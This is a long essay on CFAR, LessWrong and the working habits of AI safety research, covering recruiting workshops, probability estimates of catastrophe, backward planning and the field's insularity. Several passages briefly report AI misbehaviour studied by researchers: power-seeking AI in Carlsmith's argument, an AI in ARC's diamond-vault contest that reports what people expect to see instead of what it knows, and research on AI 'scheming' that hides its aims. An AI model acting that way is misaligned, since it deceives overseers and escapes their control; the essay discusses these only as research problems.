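The institute also recommended $88,050 for a summer programme in applied rationality under Jacob Steinhardt, then a machine learning graduate student at Stanford. CFAR helped to run the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which trained potential researchers over several weeks, and from 2018 to 2020 it held workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Salamon says these workshops were partly a recruiting aid for MIRI. She doesn't say how many people attended them or how many MIRI hired, so their results can't be compared with their cost.

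CFAR's supporters have cited the Future of Life Institute as its greatest success. In the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), one of them noted that the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had both attended workshops before helping to found the institute with several other alumni. The institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety.

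If the workshops were necessary for this, they were worth many times the money spent on them. But Tallinn had been reading Yudkowsky and worrying about AI since 2009, before CFAR existed, so a workshop can't have first interested him in the subject, though it may have introduced him to people he later worked with. The institute's later grant to CFAR is weaker evidence of outside approval than it looks, because CFAR alumni had helped found the institute.

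### The argument over cause neutrality

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced on 3 December 2016 that CFAR would concentrate on improving individual and group thinking among "the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She argued that making AI safe is a research problem, and that no opinion anyone yet holds would solve it even if widely adopted. Progress was therefore limited more by how well people reasoned together than by how many said AI safety was important.

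If 100 researchers each have a 2% chance of making an important discovery, raising that chance to 3% would produce as many discoveries, on average, as recruiting 50 more researchers of the same quality. This supports training researchers only if training can achieve such an increase, and by 2016 CFAR had little evidence that it could.

Salamon called her strategy "Brier boosting", after the score that measures forecasters' accuracy, and contrasted it with "signal boosting", or getting more people to repeat one's views. She asked people who felt that CFAR was abandoning them whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker with bad rationality skills.

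A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended a minicamp in 2011 made the most serious objection. If CFAR's staff believed that AI was the most important cause, taught mainly people who agreed and also socialised with them, they would be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported this belief. Students would then learn the best methods that encouraged work on AI, even if other methods were better. The lawyer added that CFAR would find this bias hard to notice. Anyone can check the average global temperature or count nuclear warheads, but only experts, whom CFAR was proposing to train, could judge whether it was reducing the risk from AI.

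The lawyer did not object to seminars for AI researchers, and even thought they would give CFAR a practical problem to test its theories on, but disagreed with expanding AI work from half of what CFAR did to nearly all of it. Another reader defended the change, arguing that people can plan together more easily when everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to the same aim. This helps a research team, but a school that organizes itself this way loses the people most likely to notice if the shared aim is mistaken.

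Some people wanted CFAR to stay neutral because they cared about AI safety. They expected an open focus on AI to put off the varied guests who might otherwise become interested. A guest from that year's May workshop confirmed in the comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that this could happen. The guest was very sceptical of MIRI's work, though open to persuasion, and had come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Another reader proposed having two organisations, one to teach rationality to anybody and one to work on AI, as when Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell.

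Salamon answered that CFAR was too small to pursue every use of rationality equally well, but she promised to keep part of what people had wanted from neutrality. Instructors would give students all the information the students would want, even if the instructors thought it might lead students to the wrong conclusion. They would also introduce students to good thinkers of any view. And CFAR would do nothing that would work less well if students knew how it worked, which rules out a good deal of ordinary persuasion.

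CFAR's defenders also said that it had long had this aim and was now just being more open about it. At a 2014 conference for effective altruists, its staff had described a plan to bring together capable, rational and altruistic people who could solve the world's big problems. Salamon admitted that she had not always been clear enough, especially with Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith, who had both joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She attributed this to poor planning, not an intention to deceive. One reader was relieved that CFAR was now open about its goals. Another, who had held back from giving more because CFAR seemed biased about causes, was now unwilling to give anything.

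CFAR's openness about its aim answers the complaint that it had misled people, but not the lawyer's objection, which was about the methods CFAR would come to prefer. A school can be honest about its purpose and still prefer the wrong methods. Salamon seems to have wanted to avoid this. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) started a discussion later that month, in which Salamon wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and that she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly.

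The phrase isn't necessarily a contradiction. A government may pay for pure mathematics because some of it will turn out to be useful, and still let mathematicians choose their own problems. But the arrangement stops working if the government starts rewarding them for proving theorems it likes.

### Why CFAR didn't get further

Salamon's account of CFAR's first eight years, in *Comment reply* (2022), largely bears out the lawyer's prediction. She calls it personal guesswork, and other former staff may disagree. But it is more credible than a favourable account would have been, because she was describing her own mistakes.

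CFAR had mostly kept or dropped classes based on whether the staff found them convincing and whether students enjoyed them and seemed to change. Checking whether a class helped anyone with a difficult problem outside the workshop was slow and gave uncomfortable results, so people who skipped it produced more material and attracted more attention. Students' own goals weren't much of a check either, because many wanted to succeed at things like public speaking or a career, where people can feel they are making progress by getting better at impressing others.

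Salamon had hoped that fear of AI would keep the teaching honest. Yudkowsky had said that having something to protect would have this effect. She found that it took far too long to learn whether a technique helped with AI safety, but she could see much sooner whether it made people change careers, admire CFAR or defer to MIRI. She had told herself to help people think and not to persuade them, but she often chose what to teach based on these quicker results.

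Her example is internal double crux, a version of double crux for one person. A student spent about 90 minutes in conversation with herself about whether the risk from AI was real. One side was the abstract argument, and the other was what she actually expected to happen. She answered each in turn until she reached a view she could accept from both sides. Salamon based the technique partly on how mathematicians read a proof. Even when they can see that each step is valid, they keep questioning themselves until the result seems obvious.

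She gave the exercise a prominent place in the workshops for computer scientists and in the summer fellows programme, in significant part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. Persuasiveness is a poor test of a method of reasoning. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is a serious danger. If the exercise convinces 60% of people when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't, being convinced should raise her estimate to 75%. If it convinces 60% either way, her estimate should stay at 50%. An instructor can't tell these two exercises apart by seeing that 60% of a class was convinced.

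Salamon came to suspect that students often used the exercise to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. A man she calls Bob had burned out while working on AI safety and was worried about going back. After a session with her he was no longer very worried, so he went back, and about a year later he burned out again. His worry had been a better guide than the argument that overcame it. Salamon says she has a number of similar stories, but we can't tell from them how often the exercise did harm, because she had no comparable record of the sessions that went well.

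MIRI kept some of its research private, so at the recruiting workshops Salamon wanted guests to judge MIRI by how well the people there seemed to think. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about views that might look foolish or that went against MIRI's. She chose classes partly to make the organisers look competent. She told herself that she was showing guests true evidence, but she had worked backwards from wanting them to trust her. This approach would have worked less well if the guests had known about it, so it broke the promise she had made in 2016.

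CFAR got useful feedback on some of its work. When it helped MIRI's researchers directly, it could see whether they made progress, and at least one technique entered the curriculum that way. Salamon also thinks the ordinary workshops did many people real good, often by introducing them to friends and collaborators. One reader of *Comment reply* thought CFAR had got quite far, but had combined teaching rationality, where feedback is poor, with AI safety, where there is even less.

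### The pause and the return

CFAR was less active after 2020. That year Salamon had what she describes as something of an existential crisis, when she came to doubt her methods of getting large numbers of people to agree, both at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI. CFAR held some free, experimental workshops in Prague in 2022, then none of its standard workshops for three years. In June 2025 a few instructors taught a short programme at a summer camp (Kingsley, 2025, *New CFAR workshop pilot program*). A full workshop followed in California that November, and another near Austin in January 2026. CFAR scheduled a third for 30 September to 4 October 2026 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

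About two thirds of the new programme is old material, including trigger-action plans. The rest is meant to help people use the techniques without overriding parts of themselves that they don't understand. All the instructors now work very part-time, partly so that their income doesn't depend on CFAR continuing. Guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on their income. In 2025, CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and $166,000 from a private donor, but it missed its year-end fundraising goal.

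Salamon now tries not to influence guests unless she is equally willing to let them influence her. She believes the November workshop achieved this, because the instructors felt relaxed and enjoyed reading the guests' comments. A staff member who left in 2019 said publicly that he would discourage friends and family from attending. In his experience, some staff had put their own agendas ahead of guests' interests. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of guests. He declined to give details, so the charge is hard to assess. He also said he wouldn't put much weight on assurances from the people concerned, and so far the evidence of improvement is mostly their own impressions.

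### How other people got in

Salamon estimates that when she began working on existential risk from AI in 2008, about twenty people were doing so, the equivalent of perhaps five working full-time. Yudkowsky's essays could probably have reached nearly all of them. By the time of her 2016 announcement, she could point to President Obama, *The Economist* and an open letter with eight thousand signatures as signs that the subject had become respectable. A student could by then hear about it from a newspaper or a professor. If, for example, LessWrong supplied 15 of the first 20 people and 300 of a later 2,000, its share would have fallen from 75% to 15% even though the number of people it supplied grew twentyfold.

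These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety researchers how they entered the field. Respondents to the regular survey of effective altruists are asked how they first heard of the movement. LessWrong was one of the most common answers among people who joined in the early years, but more recent members are much more likely to name a friend or 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Most respondents don't work on AI, and the survey doesn't cover researchers outside effective altruism.

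In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a little over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work meant to improve the long-term future. They each tended to credit several influences, including 80,000 Hours, student groups and LessWrong. But Open Philanthropy found its respondents largely through people it already knew, so it was unlikely to reach someone who had moved into safety from an ordinary machine learning job. LessWrong also surveys its users about how they found the forum, but those surveys leave out people who never used it.

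Such gaps could change the answer substantially. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers entered through LessWrong and 800 through university departments, effective altruism or machine learning companies. If a survey reaches half of the first group and a tenth of the second, its sample will contain 100 and 80 people respectively, and LessWrong's share will appear to be 56% instead of 20%. The categories also overlap. Steinhardt was a machine learning researcher at Stanford who also ran a rationality programme, and a survey that allowed him one answer would record only one of these.

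The newer training programmes have similarly mixed origins. MATS, which pairs people with experienced researchers for several months, began in late 2021 under a university group, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its first mentor, Evan Hubinger, worked at MIRI, and its scholars went to Berkeley, where much of the rationalist community lives. The university, MIRI and the community around LessWrong could therefore each claim some credit for a researcher who started at MATS.

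MATS says that about four fifths of its alumni now work in AI safety. CFAR has no such figure, and if it did, the two would measure different things. People apply to MATS because they already want to work on AI safety, whereas many of the people who came to CFAR wanted help with their careers or relationships and heard about AI while they were there. MATS also gives its scholars a research project, so a mentor can see within a few months whether they are good at the work. Salamon wished CFAR had had that kind of feedback.

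## Which working habits of AI safety research come from LessWrong?

Many AI safety researchers put a percentage on how likely they think a catastrophe is. They post unfinished arguments, plan by asking what would solve the whole problem, and give little weight to credentials or peer review. These habits were common on LessWrong before AI safety offered more than a few jobs. The one most likely to have started there is posting unfinished arguments with a stated level of confidence. The forum took most of the others from elsewhere and passed them on to people worried about AI.

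### A study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues tried to describe, as outsiders, how people in AI safety work. Their study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the online journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is the arrangements through which people in a field come to know things. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina explained the idea in a 1999 book that compared particle physicists, who may share one experiment among hundreds of people, with molecular biologists, who mostly work at their own benches. The two groups have different ways of deciding what counts as a result and whom to believe.

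Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed a close-knit group at the edges of academic and industry events. She wanted to see what would happen when the group received a great deal of money. In 2022 the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed and her colleagues started with that fund when they set out to find who worked on AI safety, according to *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink.

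Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, analysed four places where the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A contest that the Future Fund announced in September 2022 shows how this can happen. The fund's staff estimated that if anyone built advanced AI by 2070, there was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. They offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change this or their other estimates. Entrants had to learn the community's questions and answer them in its terms, and many posted their entries on its forums.

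The study shows that these practices exist and are connected, but not how many researchers follow them, because it describes a community without counting its members. Starting with one fund also made the study more likely to find a close-knit community, since people who share a funder tend to know each other. Economists also circulate drafts and mathematicians also offer prizes, but the study mostly leaves out other groups that work on AI, so we can't tell from it which practices are peculiar to AI safety.

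The study also does not separate LessWrong's influence from that of effective altruism, because it treats the overlapping groups as one. Interviews might do better, since researchers could say where they learned their working habits. Ahmed has been interviewing people who work on alignment, and Science & Justice Research Center (2025) announced a talk on her preliminary findings. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. The worry is therefore much older than LessWrong, but people who share it may have different working habits.

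### Putting a number on beliefs

Yudkowsky had taught his readers that belief comes in degrees, which should follow probability theory. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007), he added that a person's beliefs should lead them to expect particular observations. LessWrong's readers took up assigning probabilities as a pastime. Some recorded their predictions on PredictionBook, a website that scored them, and the forum's surveys asked for the probability of claims such as the existence of God and the success of cryonics.

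Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, applied the habit to AI in a 2021 report. He divided the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build very capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
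| Building systems that don't seek power will be much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. The following year Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

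The numbers help accuracy by showing where people disagree. A reader who finds 5% absurdly low can look down the list for the figure she would change, which is harder with an essay that calls the risk "serious". But small differences compound when they run in the same direction. Someone who gives each claim 60% ends up with 5%, while giving each 90% results in 53%. Yudkowsky has complained that people who divide an argument like this tend to go too low, because they don't fully imagine the earlier steps having come true when they judge the later ones. The list also leaves out disasters that would happen in other ways.

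People in the field now call the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from well-known researchers, including 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run companies that build AI, have given figures of about 10% to 25%. Hendrix recalls that US Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his forums on AI and tried to get everyone's estimate.

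We will hardly ever learn from events which of these estimates was better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%. If the century passes safely, that favours the second person's estimate by a factor of only 1.1, because he thought survival 99% likely and she thought it 90% likely. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare them. The estimates still help people decide what to do, because someone who says 50% should be willing to give up much more to reduce the risk than someone who says 1%.

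Forecasts about the next year or two are more useful for learning. In January 2025, the Alignment Forum's *Forecasting & Prediction* collection included a post in which Nikola Jurkovic graded his own AI predictions for 2024. Someone who does this every year can find out whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

LessWrong didn't invent any of this. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had explained probabilities as the odds at which a person would bet. Robin Hanson, the economist who helped start Overcoming Bias, had been arguing for markets in predictions since about 1990, and Philip Tetlock had been scoring political experts since the 1980s. Effective altruists brought their own estimates of lives saved per dollar. The forum probably did make the habit more common among people who worried about AI, though, and some of them took it further.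 Han, in *Rat Traps*, an essay about the rationalists' writing, names Katja Grace among LessWrong's top writers. She went on to lead surveys that asked thousands of machine learning researchers for probabilities. In one, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

### Posting arguments before they are finished

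Rationalists often open a post with a line giving its "epistemic status". The author might write that she is 70% confident, or that she had the idea yesterday and hasn't checked it. Han considers this a novel technique in the early days of Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander began in 2013 after several years of writing for LessWrong, but complains that Alexander's fans then wore it out. Gwern Branwen, another writer popular on the forum, was already labelling his essays by how confident he was. He credits the idea to a blogger called muflax and takes his scale of words from a study of how intelligence agencies express uncertainty.

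In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posted a long draft report on when AI might transform the world. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. She warned that many of her numbers were still changing and that the report might contain errors, and she asked people not to share its graphs without this context. Readers argued about her assumptions for months. Two years later she published an update that moved the median to about 2040 and explained what had changed her mind.

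Cotra's post appeared on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research that LessWrong's team opened in 2018. The site replaced a smaller forum where MIRI and others had discussed their theories. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other people can reply. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, new members must first gain "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that having a job in alignment isn't enough. The forum therefore has something like a journal's gatekeeping, but it judges authors by what they have written for the community and lets them publish without waiting for a referee.

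Posting early can make research more accurate, because critics can find a mistake before the author builds a year's work on it. It also saves time, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI soon. A label stating the author's confidence is more helpful if readers can check it. If she says she is 70% confident in each of twenty claims, readers can eventually count how many were right, but no result could show that she was wrong to call them "speculative". Readers may also remember a striking claim and forget the warning above it, as Cotra evidently feared they would with her graphs.

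AI safety researchers would probably have published quickly even without LessWrong, because machine learning also had a culture of fast publication. Its researchers have largely given up established journals for preprint servers, where they can share a paper before anyone has reviewed it. But the habit of saying how likely the work is to be wrong does seem to come from LessWrong and the blogs around it. A preprint is normally a finished paper that presents its results as firmly as a journal article would. Programmers release software early and fix it later, and economists circulate working papers for years, but neither group usually says how likely its work is to be wrong.

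### Planning backwards

People around LessWrong have tended to favour planning backwards, which means imagining a world in which AI turned out to be safe and asking what must have happened first. The alternative is to start with what today's systems do badly and try to improve them. Planning backwards resembles Salamon's 2010 advice to work out what a goal requires before starting work.

Yudkowsky defended the approach in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), an imaginary conversation in a world that has rockets but no theory of orbits. Most people want to point a rocket at the Moon and steer when it goes off course. A few mathematicians are trying to work out how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Their critics find this pointless, since nobody wants to fire cannonballs. The mathematicians answer that if they can't describe a working path even in a simple case,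 they don't understand what they are asking the rocket to do.

Suppose an AI will be safe only if people solve three separate problems, and their chances of solving them are 90%, 80% and 10%. The chance of solving all three is 7.2%. Solving the easiest problem for certain would raise this only to 8%, but improving the chance on the hardest from 10% to 20% would double it to 14.4%. A researcher who starts with the whole problem will therefore see that she should work on its hardest part. But if she has the list of problems wrong, she may spend years on one that nobody needed to solve.

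The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest based on backward planning. In December 2021 it described an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People check the diamond through a camera, but a thief could put a picture in front of the lens, and the AI might know this while the people see nothing wrong. Contestants proposed ways to train the AI to report what it knows. Anyone could defeat a proposal by describing a case, however unusual, in which the AI would instead learn to report what people expected to see. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but nobody solved the problem.

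This way of working helps researchers be effective, because it keeps them from polishing something that won't matter. It can also help them be accurate, since the rules reward finding faults. But a method that fails in a strange imaginary case may work in every case that ever arises, so researchers can also use the standard to reject useful work.

Company laboratories more often work through small experiments. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, contrasts an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which focuses on the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments. In 2023 a team at OpenAI studied how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. No such AI was available, so they used a model about as good as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, the best version of the method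 made GPT-4 perform nearly as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. This was only a partial success on a stand-in for the real problem, but the team had a measurable result within months. They chose the experiment by thinking about a future system, so the two approaches can work together.

MIRI and LessWrong made planning backwards prominent in AI safety, but researchers could have learned it in many other places. AI researchers programmed computers to work back from a goal in the 1950s. Charities had long drawn up a "theory of change", an account of how their work should lead to the result they want, and effective altruists routinely ask for one. Amazon's managers write the press release for a product before building it. Testing a proposal against the worst imaginable case is also standard in cryptography and theoretical computer science, which Christiano studied before he worked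 on AI safety.

Asking what work would prevent a catastrophe had become an ordinary way to discuss the field by the time of the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 experts to imagine a world that had avoided a catastrophe and to say what people had done to prevent it. The interviewer also asked them to name the most useful research direction, explain how it would reduce the risk, and say whether it could backfire.

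### Credentials and peer review

Yudkowsky left school early and taught himself, so he had a personal interest in whether arguments need credentials. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he argued that an expert's opinion is evidence because experts usually have good reasons for what they believe. Once we know those reasons and can judge them, the expert's authority adds little evidence. He added that we can never ignore authority altogether, because an expert may know of an objection we have missed.

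How much this exception matters depends on how good the reader is at finding mistakes. Suppose 90% of specialists' claims in some field are true, compared with 50% of amateurs' claims. A reader checks one argument from a specialist and one from an amateur, and finds nothing wrong with either. If she always notices mistakes, she can ignore who wrote the arguments. But if she notices only half of all mistakes, the specialist's claim is now about 95% likely to be true and the amateur's about 67%. Most readers of a technical argument miss some mistakes, so they should usually give credentials more weight than the essay's title suggests.

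The habit of posting results without peer review works best when a claim is easy to check. In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported on LessWrong that GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain strings of text, many of them Reddit usernames. Asked to repeat one, the model might produce an unrelated word or an insult. Anybody with access to the model could confirm this in a minute, so a referee would have added little. The following year two other researchers presented a systematic way to find such strings at a leading academic conference. Claims about how a future superintelligence will behave can't be tested this way, so people have to rely much more on their assessment of the argument.

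Researchers also had reasons to distrust peer review that came from machine learning rather than LessWrong. In 2014 the organisers of what is now NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers now pass papers to ChatGPT so often that another conference, ICML, has condemned the practice. Start-up culture also encouraged people to value what someone had built over where they had studied. The field was already abandoning journals, so LessWrong isn't responsible for much of their low standing.

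LessWrong offered an alternative to the usual machine learning venues, and some researchers never felt the need for another. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in those venues. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, he wrote that they usually said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy. These reasons all concern effectiveness, but the first is weak because the people a researcher already works with are the least likely to spot an assumption they all share.

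### Is the field too insular?

Transformer's article argues that AI safety researchers replaced the faults of academic life with new ones. Many live in a few places, mostly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and work with, live with and date one another. They also depend on a small group of funders with ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article states.

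People may mistake agreement for evidence. Suppose five researchers each have a 70% chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four follow the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, even though all five agree. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something like this happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. He calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and blames Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers who share their views. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject reinvent methods they could have looked up.

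In a 2025 paper, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a similar complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims from people. They compared it with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers read too much into the apes' behavior because they badly wanted them to talk. They wrote that a small, overlapping group had produced most of the work on scheming, and that its members already expected very powerful AI soon. Several of these critics themselves worked in AI safety, at the UK government's AI safety institute.

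People inside the field have good replies to some of these criticisms. Until recently, most academics dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, so researchers who shared it had few colleagues to talk to except one another. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Hiring someone you know is also quicker than vetting a stranger, and scientists in other fields marry one another and share funders too. These replies explain how the field became insular and what it gained, but they don't show that its members would notice if they were all wrong.

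The field's critics have faced the same difficulty. The editors of the special issue that carried Ahmed's study told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to publish because reviewers found them too critical. The editors collected the papers, and the authors reviewed one another's work. This may have been fair to papers that had met with hostile reviewers, but AI safety researchers came to rely on each other in the same way.

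Field's survey gives some idea of how widely AI safety concepts have spread. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He asked how well they knew various terms, and the table shows how many had never heard of each one or knew only the name.

| Term | Unfamiliar to |
|---|---|
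| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seeking the same means) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

The last three terms come from mainstream machine learning. Only 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 8% said this of coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The field's central idea had spread much further than its theory. But more than 40% of the experts didn't know two standard terms from their own subject, so not knowing a term is weak evidence that the people who use it keep to themselves.

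Field suggests that people may doubt the risk because they don't know the research. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry might also have led people to learn the term. Field asked participants to read a short passage, in most cases an argument about the danger of advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support the theory that sceptics mainly lack information, though a short passage conveys much less than the research literature. Half of the respondents already thought advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

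The survey's sample was small, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey. Field's finding that these researchers knew less about machine learning than other respondents is therefore weak evidence about AI safety researchers in general.

### The habits in companies and governments

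Most of the habits have survived the move into large institutions, some better than others. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted on the Alignment Forum that a popular method for finding concepts inside language models had done worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests. The team said it would give the popular method less priority. A journal might not have published this result, but posting it let other teams use it immediately.

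Two months later the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute explained its research agenda on the same forum. The team planned to start with a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, and look for gaps in it. This is planning backwards, but engineers had been writing safety cases for nuclear plants and oil rigs for decades, so the form of the safety case owes little to LessWrong. The team also hoped to hand some of the gaps to specialists, such as theoretical computer scientists, who had never worked on alignment and whose judgement the community hadn't shaped.

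Companies have made it harder to publish unfinished work. A former OpenAI employee described its review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who mostly worried about how a paper would look. Another told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Researchers who expect a refusal may never start the project. Those at such companies can still think in probabilities and plan backwards from a catastrophe, but they may not be free to post their conclusions on LessWrong.

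Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the field now needs different habits. In a 2024 talk to effective altruists in Boston, he divided its history into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and elsewhere, which required questioning what everyone else took for granted. In the second wave, they founded organisations and made grants. It made sense to try many things in the hope of a few great successes, because a failed project usually just closed. In the present wave, which has brought AI safety summits and government institutes, a mistake can do very large-scale harm. He gave the example of regulation that obstructs the safety techniques it was meant to promote.

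Ngo called this history stylised and told his audience to discount his more provocative claims by about a fifth. He also treated AI safety and effective altruism as one story, so we can't use his account to tell which of them produced a given habit. But it does explain why a habit might work well at one time and badly at another. When almost nobody read LessWrong, a bold argument with a mistake in it wasted an afternoon of its readers' time. If officials act on such an argument, they need to know whether anyone outside the forum has checked it.

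Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that a technical community warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. A lawyer writing on Transformer discussed funders who measure success by how many people they convert to full-time work on AI safety. The lawyer wrote that someone who constantly hears that her research matters may find it harder to judge whether it does.

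## Can the aim of winning conflict with believing and saying what is true?

A researcher who overestimates how much her work matters may work harder as a result. Correcting the mistake would make her beliefs more accurate but could leave her further from her goals, so the two kinds of rationality can conflict. Honesty can also hinder her goals, because a true statement may frighten donors or help a rival. From 2018 MIRI faced both problems in deciding how much to publish, how much hope to express and what to tell the public.

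### False beliefs that seem to help

Athletes are a common example of people who may do better by deceiving themselves. In 1991 Joanna Starek and Caroline Keating reported that swimmers who qualified for a national championship scored higher on a test of self-deception than those who didn't. Patients may feel better after taking a sugar pill they believe is a drug, and soldiers may hold out longer if they wrongly think help is coming.

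A reader of Econlib (2007) compared bias to the voltage engineers apply to a vacuum tube so it can amplify a signal. He suggested that people get out of bed because they are biased towards getting something done. But wanting to get something done is a desire rather than a false belief, so people can keep it and still see the world accurately. Robin Hanson replied that people could ignore small biases, but that this is harder to defend if they make large mistakes in choosing their causes.

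In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, a 2007 essay from the *Against Doublethink* series in the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can rationally choose to believe a useful falsehood. To choose well, a person has to know what would follow from believing the truth and what would follow from believing the falsehood. She is gambling unless she has an accurate picture of her situation, and once she has one, she can't discard it at will, any more than she can decide to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky's example is a driver who overrates his skill and doesn't bother with a seat belt. He may be happy for years before he crashes and loses a leg. He can't tell whether the peace of mind is worth the risk unless he knows how well he drives.

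The argument is good advice for the driver, but it doesn't cover every choice about what to believe. A person can know how a belief affects people in general without knowing the truth about herself. Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and there is no cure. Most people in this position decline the test, often because they expect to live more happily without the result. They know the odds, so they aren't choosing blindly, and they don't believe anything false. People can also acquire a flattering belief without deciding to, as the swimmers presumably did. The essay gives them a reason not to rely on the belief to help them, but no reason to think it is harming them.

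The swimming study can't show that self-deception made anyone faster, since winning races may also make people think well of themselves. Experiments are more informative. Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore found in 2015 that making people more optimistic about a task led them to persist longer, but improved their performance less than other people had predicted. In a 2002 study by Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues, raising students' confidence led them to make more errors of logic in the game Mastermind. Confidence may help more in a race, where the main danger is giving up, than in a puzzle, where it is failing to check your reasoning.

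Patients seem able to get some of the benefit of a placebo without holding a false belief about what is in the pill. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave openly labelled placebo pills to some of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, and told them truthfully that such pills had helped patients in other trials. After three weeks 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no pills. In a larger trial in 2021, open placebos worked about as well as disguised ones. The patients were rating their own symptoms and knew whether they had been given anything, so some of the improvement may have been in their reports rather than their symptoms.

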